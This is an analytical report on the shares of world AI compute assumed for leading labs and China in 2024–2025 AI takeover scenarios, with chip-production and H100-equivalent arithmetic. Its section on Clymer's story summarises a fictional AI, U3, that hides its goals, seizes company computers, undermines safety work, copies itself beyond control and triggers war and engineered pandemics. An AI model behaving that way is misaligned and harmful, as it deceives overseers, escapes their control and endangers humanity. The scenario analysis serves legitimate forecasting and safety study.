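# Compute shares assumed for the leading AI company and for China in the AI takeover scenarios of 2024 and 2025

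## What a share of the world's AI compute measures

"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Few companies can make those chips, and analysts can estimate how many they ship, so it makes sense to ask what share of the world's supply a company or country holds. Scenario writers asked this in 2024 and 2025 when describing how AI systems could take over AI research, improve faster and faster, and end up with more power than the humans who built them.

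Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extends current trends in chips and algorithms to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work a capable person can do) is "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with a US government project soon after. He never uses the word "forecast" in his introduction, and he grants that it "remains to be seen" whether people who think as he does are right. Joshua Clymer wrote "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" in February 2025. He is a safety researcher at Redwood Research and formerly worked at the testing organisation METR, according to The Trajectory's *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*. The "might" in his title presents the takeover only as a possibility.

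*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, followed in April 2025. In its scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the AI race, and a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, is behind. By late 2027 OpenBrain runs about 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and China's merged effort runs a little over 10 percent.

AI 2027 has the best claim of these scenarios to be called a forecast. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind it, describes its work in *About Us* as "forecasting the future of AI". It also lists Clymer's story as an example of the alternative scenarios it would pay $2,500 for. Lifland was more careful in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. They tried to get the large points right (the timing, the misalignment, the role of governments) and knew that most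 of the small ones would turn out wrong. The 2027 date was near Kokotajlo's median guess when the writing began, but his median had moved later by the time of publication. Dean did most of the work on the compute numbers, much of it early, and the team used his results in the story nearly unchanged.

### The unit

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) counts only AI-relevant chips, which excludes most of the world's processors. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A large chip made with an older manufacturing process might meet the first threshold but not the second.

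Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, scores about 15,800 on the first measure and 19.4 on the second. The bars are therefore about a quarter and a fifth of the H100's scores, just under those of the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021. Dean's rule of thumb is to count any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

Since chips differ so much, Dean converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its successor, the B200, performs about 2.5 × 10^15, so one B200 is 2.5 H100e and a data centre with 100,000 of them holds 250,000 H100e. Dean expects Nvidia's R200 to be the standard chip in 2027 and projects that it will equal 6 H100e. An actor's compute share is the H100e it holds divided by the H100e of all AI-relevant chips in the world.

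The unit measures only peak arithmetic, which suits training but not running a finished model, when the processor often sits waiting for data from memory. For that work, Dean uses a second unit based on memory bandwidth. The B200 is worth 2.5 H100s in arithmetic and 2.2 in bandwidth. The specialised chip that he imagines OpenBrain designing for itself in 2027 is worth 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in bandwidth.

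China's share also depends on whether compute is measured by computing power or by electricity. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch's chip data in gigawatts and gets about 11 percent, probably because China's chips draw more power for the same computation.

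### Whose chips, and when

Even when the unit is the same, a share of compute can vary widely depending on how chips are counted, most obviously on whether they are counted by owner or by user. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, so each would have a small share on a list of owners. Dean lists owners and end-users separately, and the same chip can be counted under Microsoft on the first list and OpenAI on the second. The 20 percent in *AI 2027* is a user share.

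The Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis shows how the share of compute a company owns can differ from the share it uses. Elon Musk's company xAI built it, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. The deal shifted compute from one AI developer to a competitor without changing any owner's share.

Some chips are hard to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud for its own customers, and OpenAI takes part of the revenue without controlling the machines. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total and estimates that including it would raise the total by about 25 percent, and by 50 percent at most.

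A company's share of the world's AI compute can overstate how much its AI lab has to use. Google owns about a quarter of the total, some 5 million H100e, while OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and much of the rest runs things like recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, uses a bit less than half of the company's total, and can't say whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more. Dean made the same correction for the end of 2024 by assuming that only about 30 percent of Google's chips were used for general AI, which lowered Google's share from 21 percent to 6 percent.

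A company's share depends on the dates used, because the totals grow so fast. Dean estimates that OpenAI rented 250,000 H100e on average over 2024 and 460,000 by December, while the world's stock grew from 4 million to 8.5 million over the year. On these figures, OpenAI had 5.4 percent of the world's stock in December and 4 percent over the year as a whole, taking the world's average as about 6.25 million. Dividing OpenAI's average by the year-end stock gives 3 percent, which is too low for either measure because the two figures cover different periods.

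The world total also depends on timing, since a chip that Nvidia has sold may not be installed yet. By Epoch's count, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 8.5 percent of the total sold, 10.6 percent of the 16 million and 14 percent of the 12 million. Epoch therefore gives OpenAI's share of operational compute as a range of 10 to 15 percent.

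China's share also depends on whether it includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and chips smuggled into China in violation of US export rules. Epoch AI leaves both out of its figure for China. Dean assigns to China about half of the compute owned in the "rest of the world", reasoning that much of it sits in Malaysia and Singapore and probably serves Chinese users or ends up in China. That step alone raises his estimate for the end of 2024 from 9 percent owned by China's four big technology companies to 14 percent used by China.

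A hypothetical company shows how these choices compound. Suppose the world's running AI compute grows steadily over one year from 8 million to 16 million H100e. Marlow, an American firm with a cloud business, ends the year owning 3.2 million. It rents 1.6 million of these to customers, runs its advertising on 0.8 million, and gives 0.8 million to its general-AI lab. The lab also rents 0.4 million in Malaysia, which brings its total to 1.2 million in December, up steadily from 0.24 million in January.

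| What one counts | Marlow (million H100e) | World (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns, year-end | 3.2 | 16 | 20% |
| Chips it uses for anything, year-end | 2.0 | 16 | 12.5% |
| Chips its lab uses, year-end | 1.2 | 16 | 7.5% |
| Chips its lab uses, average over the year | 0.72 | 12 | 6% |
| Chips its lab uses on American soil, year-end | 0.8 | 16 | 5% |
| The lab's average over the world's year-end stock | 0.72 | 16 | 4.5% |

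All six rows describe the same company in the same year, and the largest share is more than four times the smallest. The ranking of companies can also reverse. A start-up that owns no compute and rents 1.6 million H100e for general AI would have an owner share of zero but would still be ahead of Marlow's lab, with 10 percent to its 7.5 percent.

The relevant row depends on the question. The compute that a lab can use for general AI is the right measure for the speed of a research race. Ownership and location matter more for what a government could seize or pool in an emergency. It is easy to mistakenly compare one actor's owner share with another's user share, because AI developers tend to report what they rent, while the public estimates for China count what its companies have bought.

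### Why writers of scenarios want the relative figure

More compute helps an AI project in a few ways, and the simplest is that it allows larger training runs. The size of a run is the number of chips times their speed times how long they work. For example, 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, perform roughly 3 × 10^26 operations if they run at about 30 percent of peak for four months (about 10.5 million seconds). That is Dean's estimate for a single large run at OpenAI in 2024. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to *AI 2027*. A rival with a fifth of the chips would need twenty months to match the 2024 run, or would have to do a smaller one.

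Experiments matter more once AI systems do the research themselves. Lifland imagines a lab with unlimited programming labour but the same hardware and the same judgement about what to try. It could write any experiment instantly, but its hardware would limit how many it could run. He recalls that in his team's newer model, even infinite coding labour speeds up progress only about fifteenfold. Better judgement, which he calls research taste, gets more out of each experiment, so he treats it as a multiplier on experiment compute. If two labs have equally good taste, the one with more chips for experiments learns faster.

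Compute also determines how many AI researchers a lab can run. In Dean's projection, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its chips for this in early 2027, about 400,000 H100e, enough for some 300,000 copies of its model, each producing 230 tokens (word fragments) per second. He keeps the figure at 6 percent all year because more copies would use up the compute they need for their experiments. Experiments grow from 4 percent of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 35 percent at the end of 2027. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, much less reliable than his chip-production estimates.

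A lab with a million H100e can run the same experiments whether its competitor has half a million or five million. The scenario writers still care about shares of compute because they are describing a race, in which they expect a small lead to matter a great deal. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series, that during a very rapid improvement in AI "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since those months might separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones. If he is right, what matters is how much faster one side moves than the other, and the ratio of their compute is a rough first estimate of that.

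The other reason is that everyone buys from the same few suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and the Korean firm SK Hynix makes most of the fast memory used with them. Neither can double its output on short notice, so within any one year a lab gets ahead partly by outbidding others. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely causes of tight supply and a rise of about 30 percent in the hourly price of AI chips in 2026.

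A share also can't grow forever. Epoch considers a case in which the top two labs together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow their compute 33 percent faster per year than the world does. Their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five, after which their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. A forecast in which a company's compute grows much faster than the world's can therefore hold for only a limited time, which is shorter the larger the company's starting share.

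Most people who write about the AI race between the US and China agree that chips matter most. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, divides the race into compute, models and applications, with models depending on compute. Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, though it competes with Chinese labs and so has an interest in keeping chips from them.

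Aschenbrenner is the partial exception. He thinks electric power will limit the largest training clusters before chips do, and that within a few years the American lead in algorithms could be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. If so, a count of chips badly understates the American lead for as long as the algorithms stay secret. But he thinks that on the current course China will steal them, and in *AI 2027* China steals the leading company's model in early 2027. After a theft like that, the two sides have much the same software and differ mainly in how many chips they can run it on.

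## Two earlier scenarios: Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Clymer in 2025

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projects the size of the largest training cluster (a group of chips that work together to train one model) and the number of AI chips the world will make each year. His chapters on chips and China don't state what share of the world's compute anyone will hold, but dividing the first projection by the second gives a share to compare with those in *AI 2027*.

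### The largest cluster and the world's chips

Aschenbrenner starts from GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Public estimates put its cluster at about 25,000 A100s, and an H100 is two to three times as fast, so he rounds the cluster to 10,000 H100e. He estimates that it would cost about $500 million to build. He counts the cost of the whole cluster because a lab also needs the chips for experiments and failed runs. He then extrapolates the growth in compute for the largest training runs, which has been about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years.

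Total spending on AI grows more slowly in his projection, doubling each year from about $150 billion in 2024. His chip count for 2024 is 5 to 10 million H100e. It includes about 5 million Nvidia data-centre chips, some of them newer models worth two or more H100s, and the chips of Google, Amazon, Meta and AMD. One wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are printed, yields about 35 H100s, so the year's AI chips need 150,000 to 300,000 wafers. He estimates this is 3 to 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced output, depending on which production lines are included.

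| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | Its cost | Its power | World AI investment that year | AI chips shipped that year (H100e) | Chips as a share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 5–10% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | tens of millions | 25% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 100 million | 100% |
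| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 400% |

Aschenbrenner calls these estimates back-of-the-envelope. The trillion-dollar cluster he projects for 2030 would need more than 20 percent of the electricity the United States now produces. He doubts that AGI requires a cluster that big. He guesses that one costing about $100 billion or less will be enough, and that the trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

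The early part of Aschenbrenner's trend line has held up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the largest machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at about 300 MW, almost exactly what his line gives for 2025. The later part looks too steep. If the trends in that paper continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, whereas he projects $1 trillion and 100 GW. Much of the power gap comes from his assumption that an H100e always needs 1 kW. The paper finds that computation per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 each year, and at that rate his 100 million H100e would draw about 17 GW in 2030. The fivefold gap in cost remains, which suggests that his 2030 cluster is also much larger than the measured trend supports.

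### The share his figures imply

Turning his projections into shares takes a few assumptions. Shipments start at 7.5 million H100e in 2024, the midpoint of his range, and have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to reach 100 million in 2028. For 2030 he says only "many" hundreds of millions. But he expects AI chips to need nearly all of TSMC's current output in 2028 and four times that output in 2030, which suggests 400 million. The world's stock is the sum of shipments from 2024 on, ignoring older chips and chips that wear out. The last two columns below come from this arithmetic, and Aschenbrenner states none of the percentages.

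| End of year | Shipped that year (million H100e) | World stock (million H100e) | Largest cluster (million H100e) | Cluster as share of the year's chips | Cluster as share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 2026 | 27 | 49 | 1 | 3.7% | 2% |
| 2027 | 52 | 102 | 3.2 | 6% | 3% |
| 2028 | 100 | 202 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 2030 | 400 | 802 | 100 | 25% | 12.5% |

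The share rises because the largest cluster grows faster than the industry. Aschenbrenner expects this because he thinks a few leading labs will dominate. The 2030 row is the least certain, because the cluster takes a quarter of that year's output measured in chips but about an eighth measured in dollars ($1 trillion out of $8 trillion).

The world totals look reasonable. By this arithmetic, manufacturers ship about 22 million H100e over 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI counts a total of about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* is roughly 100 million for the end of 2027, nearly the same as the 102 million here. The starting point may be a little high. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that everything Nvidia shipped from 2021 through 2024 would draw as much power as 5 million H100s or a bit more. If 2024 shipments were at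 the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range, the cluster's share that year was 2 percent.

A company has more chips than its largest cluster, though, so 3 percent in 2027 is too low to compare with OpenBrain's 20 percent. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* gives a better figure, in Aschenbrenner's estimate of how many AI researchers a lab could run in 2027. He assumes a fleet of tens of millions of A100-equivalents that produces about a trillion tokens an hour, which at his prices takes 30 million of them. That is 10 to 15 million H100e, or 10 to 15 percent of the derived stock. He doesn't say that one company owns the fleet, but he compares its output with that of the few hundred researchers at a leading lab. If one company does own it, his leader has between half and three quarters of OpenBrain's share.

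The leader's share would jump if the government merged the labs. Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in, and his chapter *The Project* has "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Berg and Ho (2025), who do not predict such a project, estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that pooling American compute would give the largest project four or five times as much as it had before. A company with 10 to 15 percent of the world's stock would then have 40 to 75 percent. Their own chip count gives a lower share, about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, or roughly a quarter of the derived stock, but it includes only Nvidia's chips.

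### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that China can compete by building more than the United States and stealing what it can't invent. He says Chinese factories can already make chips at 7 nanometres, the same manufacturing generation as Nvidia's A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, made in such a factory, performs about as well as an A100, but he estimates that it delivers a third to half as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's equivalent.

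He doesn't think the extra cost matters much. The logic chip makes up less than 5 percent of what Nvidia charges for a GPU, and GPUs make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre, so a logic chip that cost ten times as much to make would raise the price of the whole data centre by about a quarter at most. This seems right, but paying more per chip only helps if the factories can produce the chips. He admits that nobody knows how many 7-nanometre chips China can make or what share of them work, and that the Ascend chips still use Western memory.

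Power is the stronger part of Aschenbrenner's case. He expects electricity to limit the largest clusters, and in the past decade China has built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity has stayed flat. Chinese chips might need twice the power for the same work, so a Chinese cluster that matched the 2028 one would draw about 20 GW instead of 10.

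Aschenbrenner doesn't state how much compute China would need. To match the largest American cluster, China would need about 5 percent of the world's stock in 2028 and 12.5 percent in 2030, all in one project. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, so the 2028 cluster would take nearly all their compute if their share stayed the same. To build it from chips like the 910B, each equivalent to a third of an H100, China would need 30 million chips. If Chinese factories got as many good chips from each wafer as TSMC does, making them in a year would require about 70,000 wafers a month. Aschenbrenner puts TSMC's 7-nanometre capacity at about 150,000 wafers a month.

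All of this assumes that China's algorithms are as good as America's. To offset with hardware the tenfold algorithmic lead that Aschenbrenner expects America to have, China would need half the world's AI chips in 2028 and more than the world's entire stock in 2030. His argument that China can compete therefore depends mostly on China stealing American algorithms. He makes the same point in *Lock Down the Labs*, where he rates the breakthroughs that labs are now working on above a cluster ten or a hundred times bigger.

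RAND, the American policy research organisation, reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold advantage from the theft would equal a little over two years of ordinary progress, and a hundredfold advantage more than four. Aschenbrenner rejects the objection that stolen methods are useless without the practical know-how behind them. He argues that Chinese labs already know how to run large training jobs, and that someone could pass on the rest of the recipe in an hour's call.

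Stealing a finished model would take even less hardware, because the thief could skip the training. Aschenbrenner's figures imply that 30 million A100-equivalents can run about 200 million AI researchers. At that rate, running 10 million would take 1.5 million A100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the derived world stock in 2027. China could then start its own rapid AI improvement, and he worries that it would move faster than the United States by taking less care.

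### Half the compute, or twice as much

If the leading American lab had half the compute Aschenbrenner assumes, and his trend of 3.2 times a year continued, it would reach each cluster size about seven months later than he projects. That delay matters little to his argument, in which AGI arrives around 2027 and a cluster of $100 billion or less is enough to train it.

It would also have half as many AI researchers, 50 million instead of the 100 million that remain after Aschenbrenner sets aside half of the fleet for experiments. He writes that "the exact numbers don't matter that much", and here he is surely right, because either number is far larger than a few hundred people.

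Aschenbrenner calls limited compute for experiments the most important bottleneck. He expects a million times more automated researchers to speed up progress only about tenfold, by using each chip at least ten times as effectively as people do. They would write code without bugs, choose better experiments and test ideas at small scale. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding mistakes and running only the most useful experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

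Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury objects that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet add little to what the leading labs achieve, which he attributes to their lack of compute. If he is right, extra researchers add little and progress depends mainly on chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on the wrong problems and don't know the labs' methods. He also points out that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI but has not pulled far ahead. A rumour about two labs is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lab's compute share is not a reliable measure of its speed.

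In the pessimistic case, research slows in proportion to the cut in chips. With half the compute, the tenfold speed-up becomes fivefold, and a decade of progress takes two years instead of one. Aschenbrenner also has a slower schedule, in which the pace of progress triples around 2027 or 2028 and reaches ten times its old speed a year later. Superintelligence still comes around the end of the decade. Doubling the lab's compute would bring it forward, again by months or about a year. Whether the United States gets there well ahead of China, the outcome he cares most about, is more sensitive to compute.

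China's share of compute hardly matters as long as the American algorithms stay secret. If China has equal hardware but algorithms ten times worse, it has a tenth of the American effective compute, and doubling its hardware raises that only to a fifth. After a theft, the two sides differ only in hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the same point about small and large labs. If both adopt the same algorithmic improvement, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

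Aschenbrenner thinks that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month lead could decide whether superintelligence goes safely, because only a country with a long lead has time to slow down. At his growth rate, a two-year lead in hardware means having ten times the rival's compute, while a two-month lead means having about 20 percent more. Each doubling of China's compute therefore shortens the United States' lead by about seven months.

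| China's largest cluster, as a share of the American one | American lead on his trend |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 24 months |
| One fifth | 17 months |
| Two fifths | 10 months |
| Four fifths | 2 months |
| Equal | none |

If China starts with a fifth of the American cluster's compute, halving its compute restores the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wants, and quadrupling it cuts the lead to the two months he fears. The same compute gap gives a shorter lead once AI does the research. If algorithms improve by five orders of magnitude in a year, as he thinks they might, a tenfold gap is worth only about ten weeks. But the side with fewer chips would also do its research more slowly, which would lengthen the lead. He gives no model for working out which effect is larger.

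### Clymer's story

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) has the AI itself take control, so it doesn't matter which country wins. The story follows a fictional company, OpenEye, which in early 2025 has AI models that can operate a computer. OpenEye uses loops of self-improvement to train a much stronger model, U3, which soon automates the company's research. Some people worry that they can no longer follow U3's reasoning or trust its goals, but competition between companies and between countries leads OpenEye to continue.

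U3 has developed goals of its own and hides them. It takes over the company's computers, undermines the safety work and spreads copies of itself to rival countries and to outside networks that nobody controls. It tricks the major powers into a war, causes a global collapse with engineered diseases, and uses industrial sites it prepared in secret to outgrow what remains of human government. A few people survive under its control.

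The outline of this plot does not depend on what share of the world's compute OpenEye or China holds. Compute mainly affects how fast the story unfolds. Half as many chips at OpenEye would slow the training of U3 and the research that U3 does afterwards. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate, the delay would be about seven months, a large part of a story that lasts two years. The extra time would help only if someone used it. In the story, people notice the warning signs early enough to raise them, but the company goes ahead anyway.

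China's compute matters through that same pressure. A Chinese rival with twice the chips would be closer behind, so OpenEye would have more reason to hurry. If the rival had half the chips, OpenEye might have room to pause, though it would still face commercial rivals. After U3 escapes, more Chinese chips may simply mean more hardware for U3 to run on, since its copies also work inside the rival countries. Doubling or halving either side's compute would then change how soon U3 wins and where its copies run, but not the ending, unless U3 was delayed long enough for people to find out what it was doing.

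## AI 2027: how many AI chips the world would have by the end of 2027

*AI 2027* describes a race between two projects and gives each a share of the world's chips. These shares require an estimate of the world total. Dean estimates that the world had about 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 and will have 100 million by December 2027, growing by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

He gets this rate from two trends. Each year, AI chips do about 1.35 times as much computation per square millimetre of silicon, and the industry makes about 1.65 times as much chip area, which multiplies to 2.23. He extrapolates from past trends and suppliers' plans, so almost none of this depends on the scenario's claims about AI research.

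### Better chips

The assumed 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency is a trend that Epoch AI measured in past chips, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects the R200 of 2027 to do six times the work of an H100, but much of that gain comes from using more silicon. The B200 has twice the silicon of the H100, and he expects the R200 to have 1.2 times the silicon of the B200, or 2.4 times that of the H100. Dividing 6 by 2.4 gives a 2.5-fold gain in work per unit of silicon over three years, close to the 2.46-fold gain that 1.35 a year would produce.

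He gets the R200 figure by multiplying the B200's by 1.2 for size, 1.7 for TSMC's finer manufacturing process and 1.1 for everything else. The combined factor is 2.24, which he rounds up to 2.4. With 2.24, an R200 equals 5.6 H100s and efficiency grows 1.33 times a year, so the forecast barely changes.

He also assumes that the average chip improves as fast as Nvidia's best. This is reasonable because Nvidia supplies, by his estimate, about 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google's chips benefit from the same advances at TSMC.

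### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip has a large logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of fast memory next to it. TSMC prints the logic dies on silicon wafers, memory companies make the stacks, and a packaging plant joins them. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

Dean doesn't expect the supply of wafers to limit AI chip production before 2028. He calculates from TSMC's revenue and prices that the company made about 2.5 million wafers on its two most advanced processes in 2023. Each wafer yields about 28 working chips the size of an H100, so TSMC could have made 70 million of them. AI chips used the equivalent of about 2 million H100-sized chips, or 3 percent, and the production lines sometimes ran at only 70 percent of capacity. AI companies can therefore get more wafers by using spare capacity or outbidding other customers. The 25 million H100-sized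 chips that he projects for 2027 would take 36 percent of TSMC's 2023 output, or about 20 percent of its 2027 output if it expands by 15 percent a year.

Packaging capacity is tighter because AI chips already use most of the advanced lines, so growth requires new ones. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the logic die and memory close together and joins them with dense wiring, so data moves fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC reportedly expanded this capacity 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, and planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean thinks it will beat that plan and double capacity every year. But newer chips are harder to package, so more of them come out faulty and the plants have to adapt their lines. To allow for this, he divides the yearly doubling by 1.2 and rounds the result from 1.67 to 1.65.

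High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of ordinary memory chips, and SK Hynix makes about 60 percent of it. Manufacturers reportedly expanded their production lines 2.5-fold in 2024, but SK Hynix expects demand to grow only 1.6-fold a year from then on. Dean again assumes that capacity doubles, then divides by 1.2 because manufacturers are moving from stacks of 8 chips to stacks of 12 and 16, which are harder to make.

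The 1.2 is Dean's judgement, and he gives no measurement to support it. Over three years it makes a large difference. If capacity doubled every year with no loss, the same arithmetic would give about 160 million H100e at the end of 2027. If capacity grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, as the suppliers planned, it would give about 93 million. Dean's optimism about new production lines and his pessimism about manufacturing difficulty nearly cancel, so his forecast is close to the suppliers' plans.

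Memory has since become a bigger part of the cost of an AI chip, accounting for nearly two-thirds of component costs according to a May 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This fits a memory bottleneck, though costs would also rise if each chip carried more memory.

Dean expects wafers to become the limit on chip production after 2027, slowing its growth to about 1.25 times a year. Europe 2031 builds on his forecast and also predicts this shift. It focuses on the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on wafers, and estimates that the world will have about 700 of them by 2031.

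### The yearly table

Dean puts the pieces together year by year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip production (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Compute production (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year-end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
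| Cost per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $110 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power per H100e | 1.3 kW | 1.0 kW | 0.75 kW | 0.7 kW | 0.55 kW |
| Power for all AI data centres | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

AI 2027 projects that the industry will make 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027. They have 2.4 times an H100's performance per square millimetre, so the year's production equals 60 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Together with the 40 million H100e that existed at the end of 2026, that makes 100 million. More than half of the world's AI compute would then be less than a year old, so a company's share at the end of 2027 would depend mostly on the chips it got that year.

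The early columns are based on sales estimates. Dean thinks Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, of which only 650,000 were actual H100s. He puts Nvidia's share of the market at about 60 percent, which implies a total of 2 million. For 2024 he estimates 5 million, with 3 million from Nvidia and 2 million from Google, Amazon, AMD and others. He checks this estimate against spending. Buyers spent roughly $180 billion on AI chips that year, and Nvidia's chip revenue was $100 billion, or 56 percent.

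He assumes that 2 million H100e existed before 2023 and that a chip lasts about four years. Retirements and rounding explain why 18 million plus 25 million comes to 40 million in his table. At the end of 2027, only chips made in the previous four years would still be in use. Production over those years (5, 11, 25 and 60 million) adds up to 101 million, which matches his total.

Only one number in the production forecast, the efficiency of the average chip in 2027, depends on the scenario's account of automated research. If efficiency grew 1.35 times a year, that chip would be 2.2 times as efficient as an H100. Dean raises this to 2.4 because he expects the leading AI companies to use AI to design their own chips, mostly for running models. Without this increase, the industry would make 55 million H100e in 2027 and the stock would reach 95 million, so about 95 percent of the forecast total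 doesn't depend on automated research.

### What the world has actually built

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold. For Nvidia, where the data are best, it splits quarterly AI computing revenue among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides each model's revenue by its average price. Epoch AI published its first total, more than 15 million H100e, in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's later count for the end of 2025, about 20 million, is a little above Dean's forecast of 18 million.

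The two totals measure nearly the same thing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 8 gives about 15,800, the rating Dean uses. Both totals also count chips that manufacturers have delivered, whether or not they are running yet.

Dean's forecast retires old chips, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* never removes a chip from its total. But Epoch's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other companies, so they leave out some older chips that Dean includes. Without retirements, Dean's forecast would give 20 million chips for the end of 2025, the same as Epoch's total. Because of the older chips missing from Epoch's data, its total should be compared with a figure from Dean's forecast between 18 and 20 million.

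Epoch AI and Dean also count slightly different chips. Epoch AI leaves out smaller designers such as Cerebras and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. It thinks these make up less than 10 percent of the world's stock, so including them could add about 2 million H100e. Epoch AI does include the H20, a weak chip Nvidia made for China that falls below Dean's minimum. Analysts think Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. A chip below Dean's minimum is worth at most about a quarter of an H100, so those H20s would add no more than about 250,000 H100e.

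The uncertainty in Epoch's estimates is larger than any of these differences. Most of its ranges for individual chips run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales through October 2025, excluding China, of 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the B200's, while Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. If each chip of the newer generation is worth 2.5 H100e, Huang's numbers come to 11.5 million H100e and Epoch's to about 10.6 million. Epoch's estimates might be slightly low, but Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close.

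Dean seems to have got the size of the stock right but its growth wrong. In his estimate, the stock roughly doubles during 2025, from 8.5 to 18 million. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies a lower starting point of about 7 million. Epoch AI also finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022 across all the companies it tracks, though part of that growth probably comes from leaving out older chips, which makes the early totals too small. For Nvidia alone, it finds growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019, almost exactly Dean's rate.

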